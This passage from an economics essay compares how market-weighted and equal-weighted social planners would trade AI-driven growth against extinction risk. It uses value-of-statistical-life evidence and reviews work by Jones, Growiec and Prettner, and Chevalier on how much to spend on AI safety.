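| Utility from one more unit, at the margin | 0.02 | 9 |
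| Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption (v) | 48 | 1.33 |

If one unit is $40,000, a year of life is worth about $13.4 million to each of the ten and about $18,000 to each of the ninety. The lives of the ten make up almost 99 percent of what extinction would destroy in the market-weight planner's total, but 16 percent in the equal-weight planner's total.

The next table shows the highest yearly risk each planner would accept. In the second row, the total dollar gain is the same, but all of it goes to the ten.

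| Who gains | Limit for each of the ten | Limit for each of the ninety | Market weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's consumption grows by 10% | 0.21% | 7.5% | 0.29% | 6.3% |
| Only the ten gain | 0.30% | 0% | 0.29% | 0.05% |

Equal weighting raises the acceptable risk more than twentyfold when everyone gains, but lowers it to about a sixth when only the ten gain. The market-weight planner accepts 0.29 percent in both cases, since a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. These figures illustrate the rules and are not estimates for any real society.

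A little sharing would reverse the result. If the ninety received 1.2 percent of the total gain, the equal-weight planner would accept as much risk as the market-weight planner, and with any larger share it would accept more. But if AI reduced the ninety's consumption by 1 percent, perhaps by taking some of their work, the equal-weight planner would reject AI even with no risk of extinction. Chen's household blocked AI for a similar reason.

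A more extreme planner cares only about the worst-off person. Economists associate this view with the philosopher John Rawls, and Growiec and Prettner include it among three classic social welfare functions. This planner would accept a risk of 7.5 percent if everyone gains, but no risk if only the ten do.

### Why we can't simply combine the two effects

In the original example population, the ninety are both poorer and more risk-averse, with a γ of 6. The formula gives an absurd answer for this population, so we can't use it to tell whether their caution or their poverty matters more.

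If someone has γ = 6 and v is 6 at average consumption, then

v(c) = 6.2c^5 − 0.2.

This is negative when c is below about 0.50, which implies that anyone who consumes less than half the average would be better off dead. The ninety consume a third of the average, so an equal-weight planner would count their deaths as a benefit.

The formula also fails with γ = 2 for people who are poor enough. Utility of 7 − 1/c implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. A great many people live on less than that and clearly want to stay alive.

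This is a problem for a claim Jones has made about whole countries. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an interview published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he suggests that poorer nations might tolerate more AI risk. That may be true, but his utility function can't be used to estimate how much more, since it breaks down for the people the claim is about. In the same interview he suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. So the poor and these entrepreneurs could both favour going ahead, for different reasons.

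We could avoid the problem by choosing a separate ū for each person, so that everyone's v is 6 at their own level of consumption. Rich and poor would then agree about small gains. For growth of 10 percent, everyone would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 percent, whatever their γ. But they would disagree about very large gains. By Jones's formula, someone with γ = 2 would accept a 7.1 percent risk for infinite consumption, while someone with γ = 6 would accept only 0.5 percent. The poorer, more cautious ninety would again accept less risk than the rich.

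Whether poverty makes people more willing to gamble on AI therefore depends on how v changes with income. Economists have a good deal of evidence about this.

### What people pay to stay alive

The $10 million figure for an American life is a value of a statistical life, or VSL. A VSL is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. Economists estimate it from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, from purchases of safety equipment, and from surveys.

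The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, someone with twice the income has twice the VSL, so v is the same for rich and poor. If it is above 1, v rises with income, and poorer people should be more willing to risk their lives for a given percentage gain. If it is below 1, they should be less willing.

The utility formula makes a definite prediction. The dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, u(c) rises by 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent, so the elasticity is

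γ + 1/v.

With γ = 2 and v = 6, this is about 2.2, which is why the gap between rich and poor was so wide in the example.

Actual estimates are much lower. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* draws on 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries and finds that the elasticity is usually at or slightly above 1. Surveys that ask people what they would pay give elasticities of 1.33 to 1.45, while studies of wages and purchases give 0.71 to 1.35. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) finds 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 in other countries.

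The next table repeats the planners' calculation with different elasticities, keeping v at 6 for someone with average consumption. The value of v at each level of consumption also determines how much an extra dollar is worth to each person, because v depends on the ratio of utility to marginal utility. Market weights give the same limit whether everyone's consumption grows by 10 percent or the ten receive the whole gain.

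| Income elasticity of the VSL | Market weights | Equal weights, everyone gains | Equal weights, only the ten gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| About 2.2 (γ = 2) | 0.29% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

With an elasticity of 1, the two planners accept the same risk when everyone's consumption grows by the same percentage. With the lower elasticity found within the United States, equal weighting accepts somewhat less risk in that case. The twentyfold reversal in the example comes from assuming γ = 2, which the evidence on what people pay for their own safety doesn't support. When the gains go only to the rich, equal weighting accepts less risk in every row.

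The case for a reversal is stronger between countries. The OECD finds elasticities of 1.16 to 2.14 in low- and middle-income countries, though it warns that its results for separate country groups rest on smaller samples. If the elasticity is 1.5, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a v of 1.9 instead of 6. They would accept a yearly risk of about 5 percent for growth of 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the American. An equal-weight planner for the whole world could therefore accept more risk than one for the United States, provided the world's poor shared in the growth.

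These estimates have their own weaknesses. They come from small risks that people face individually, and a poor person may take a dangerous job because no safer one is available. A low VSL among poor people mostly reflects how much they need the money for other things, and doesn't mean that they care less about staying alive.

### A conflict with the evidence from finance

If the formula is right, low elasticities also imply a low γ. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, assumes an elasticity between 0.5 and 1 and calculates that γ would have to be only about 0.3 to 0.8. (The slides are dated 2023 but discuss a 2025 paper.) Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, had already called this an anomaly. Financial studies put γ above 1, often far above it, but even a γ below 1 is hard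 to reconcile with the elasticities of 0.5 to 0.6 that he cites.

This makes it risky to take γ from share prices, wealth-weighted or not, and use it to decide how much danger of extinction to accept. The market's γ of 2.5 would imply a VSL elasticity of about 2.7, and the equal-weight planner's 5.6 would imply about 5.8. Neither is close to the elasticity estimated from people's choices about their own safety, and correcting the market estimate for unequal wealth widens the gap.

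But with a γ of 0.8, utility would have no ceiling, so Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which is partly why he concentrates on higher values. VSL estimates can't settle the question because they come from people with ordinary incomes. They show how the value of life changes between, say, $20,000 and $200,000 a year, but not whether well-being levels off at $20 million. A person could behave as though γ were 0.8 at the incomes we observe and still care very little about becoming a thousand times richer.

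It seems better to use the measured value of life directly when growth is modest, since γ barely affects the answer. For a huge boom, the answer depends on how much extreme wealth would benefit people, and we can't learn much about that from share prices or wages.

### Would opinion surveys settle it?

The usual questions about whether AI is worrying or exciting mix people's tolerance of risk with their beliefs about how large it is, as insurance prices do. Comparing rich and poor people's answers is therefore a less direct test of tolerance than it seems. If a cleaner wants to stop AI and a lawyer doesn't, the cleaner may simply think extinction is more likely.

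They could also disagree because the cleaner expects to lose their job while the lawyer expects a raise. In the planners' rules, that is a difference in g_i, not v_i. To measure tolerance, a survey would have to state the chance of extinction and the change in the respondent's income, then vary both. It would also help to ask whether people would accept the gamble on everyone's behalf, since someone might take a risk with their own life that they wouldn't impose on their children.

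### Why two models give such different limits

Growiec and Prettner treat a γ of 2 as the realistic case. At that value, their planner accepts an extinction risk of only about 1 in 100,000 in exchange for growth of 30 percent a year. Jones's planner, also with γ = 2, would accept a 7.1 percent risk, but in exchange for infinite consumption.

Most of the difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and set utility at zero for someone who consumes only that minimum. Their published figures fit their formula if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. With γ = 1, a year of life is then worth 10.8 years of consumption, not far from Jones's 6. But with γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for the average American.

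If their planner used Jones's utility function, 7 − 1/c, with the same growth and discount rates, it would accept a risk of 7.8 percent. That is several thousand times their figure of 1 in 100,000, even though γ is still 2. So their figure is poor evidence of what a cautious society would accept, because it relies on a value of life that nobody's behaviour supports. Changing γ in a model can also change the value of life, unless the modeller adjusts the utility function to keep it fixed, as Jones does.

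Growiec and Prettner suggest that γ = 1 could represent a planner who accounts for the competition and the bold lab leaders pushing AI forward. This seems reasonable for predicting what will happen, but a poor reason to accept more risk on behalf of people who don't share that boldness.

Their broader conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, doesn't depend on γ = 2. Even with γ = 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This loss is smaller than it sounds because, when consumption grows by 30 percent a year, it sets people back by only about seven years.

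### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more conventional value of life. He takes AI development as given and asks how much a representative American should pay to make it safer. He assumes γ = 2, a life worth $10 million and a 1 percent chance of extinction over about ten years. In his model, spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP on safety would achieve half of that maximum reduction.

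On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. Including one future generation raises this to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

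γ matters much less here than in the decision about whether to accept AI. Putting the market's 2.5 into Jones's equation gives spending of about 15 percent of GDP, and putting in 5.6 gives about 11 percent. The more risk-averse planner spends *less*, because the value of life is fixed and a higher γ makes it more painful to give up consumption today. Someone who used the market's γ by mistake would therefore slightly overstate how much society should spend on safety.

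Who pays matters more. Suppose everyone's v is 6, as it would be with a VSL elasticity of 1, and a safety measure would remove a one-time extinction risk of 0.1 percent. If everyone in the example population gave up the same percentage of consumption, both planners would accept a permanent loss of 0.6 percent. If only the ten rich people paid, the market-weight planner would still give up about 0.6 percent of the population's total consumption, but the equal-weight planner would give up 2.7 percent. The equal-weight planner would give up more because taking a dollar from the rich does less harm, while the protection covers everybody.

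### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

All of these models count extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Jones points out that his planner is indifferent between a policy that kills 10 percent of the population for certain and one with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Many people think the second is much worse, because it could end humanity's future. A planner who agreed would accept less risk, whatever the weights. Growiec and Prettner cite an argument by Robson and Samuelson that evolution should have made people more averse to risks they all share than to equally large risks they face separately. If so, people's choices about their own safety would understate how much they mind extinction.

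Governments' behaviour suggests the opposite. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimates that about $3 billion of US spending on asteroid protection halved the danger from an asteroid that could destroy the country, reducing the chance over ten years by about 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, that is equivalent to saving roughly 4,000 lives at about $0.75 million each. Jones's figure is $7.5 million per life.

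This doesn't show that Americans care ten times less about extinction than about ordinary deaths. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 percent said NASA should not work on it. People may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and they can't easily tell whether a government is spending enough. Chevalier thinks this problem will be worse for AI, because nobody can measure the danger the way astronomers can track an asteroid.

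Countries also have an incentive to leave risk reduction to others, since protection from extinction benefits everyone. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed AI down, countries where people have more to gain from immediate growth might respond by taking more risk. An equal-weight planner for the whole world would count both the benefits to those countries and the danger to everyone else. A government that answers only to its own citizens would ignore most of that danger, so it might accept more risk than the planner even if it weighted its own citizens equally.
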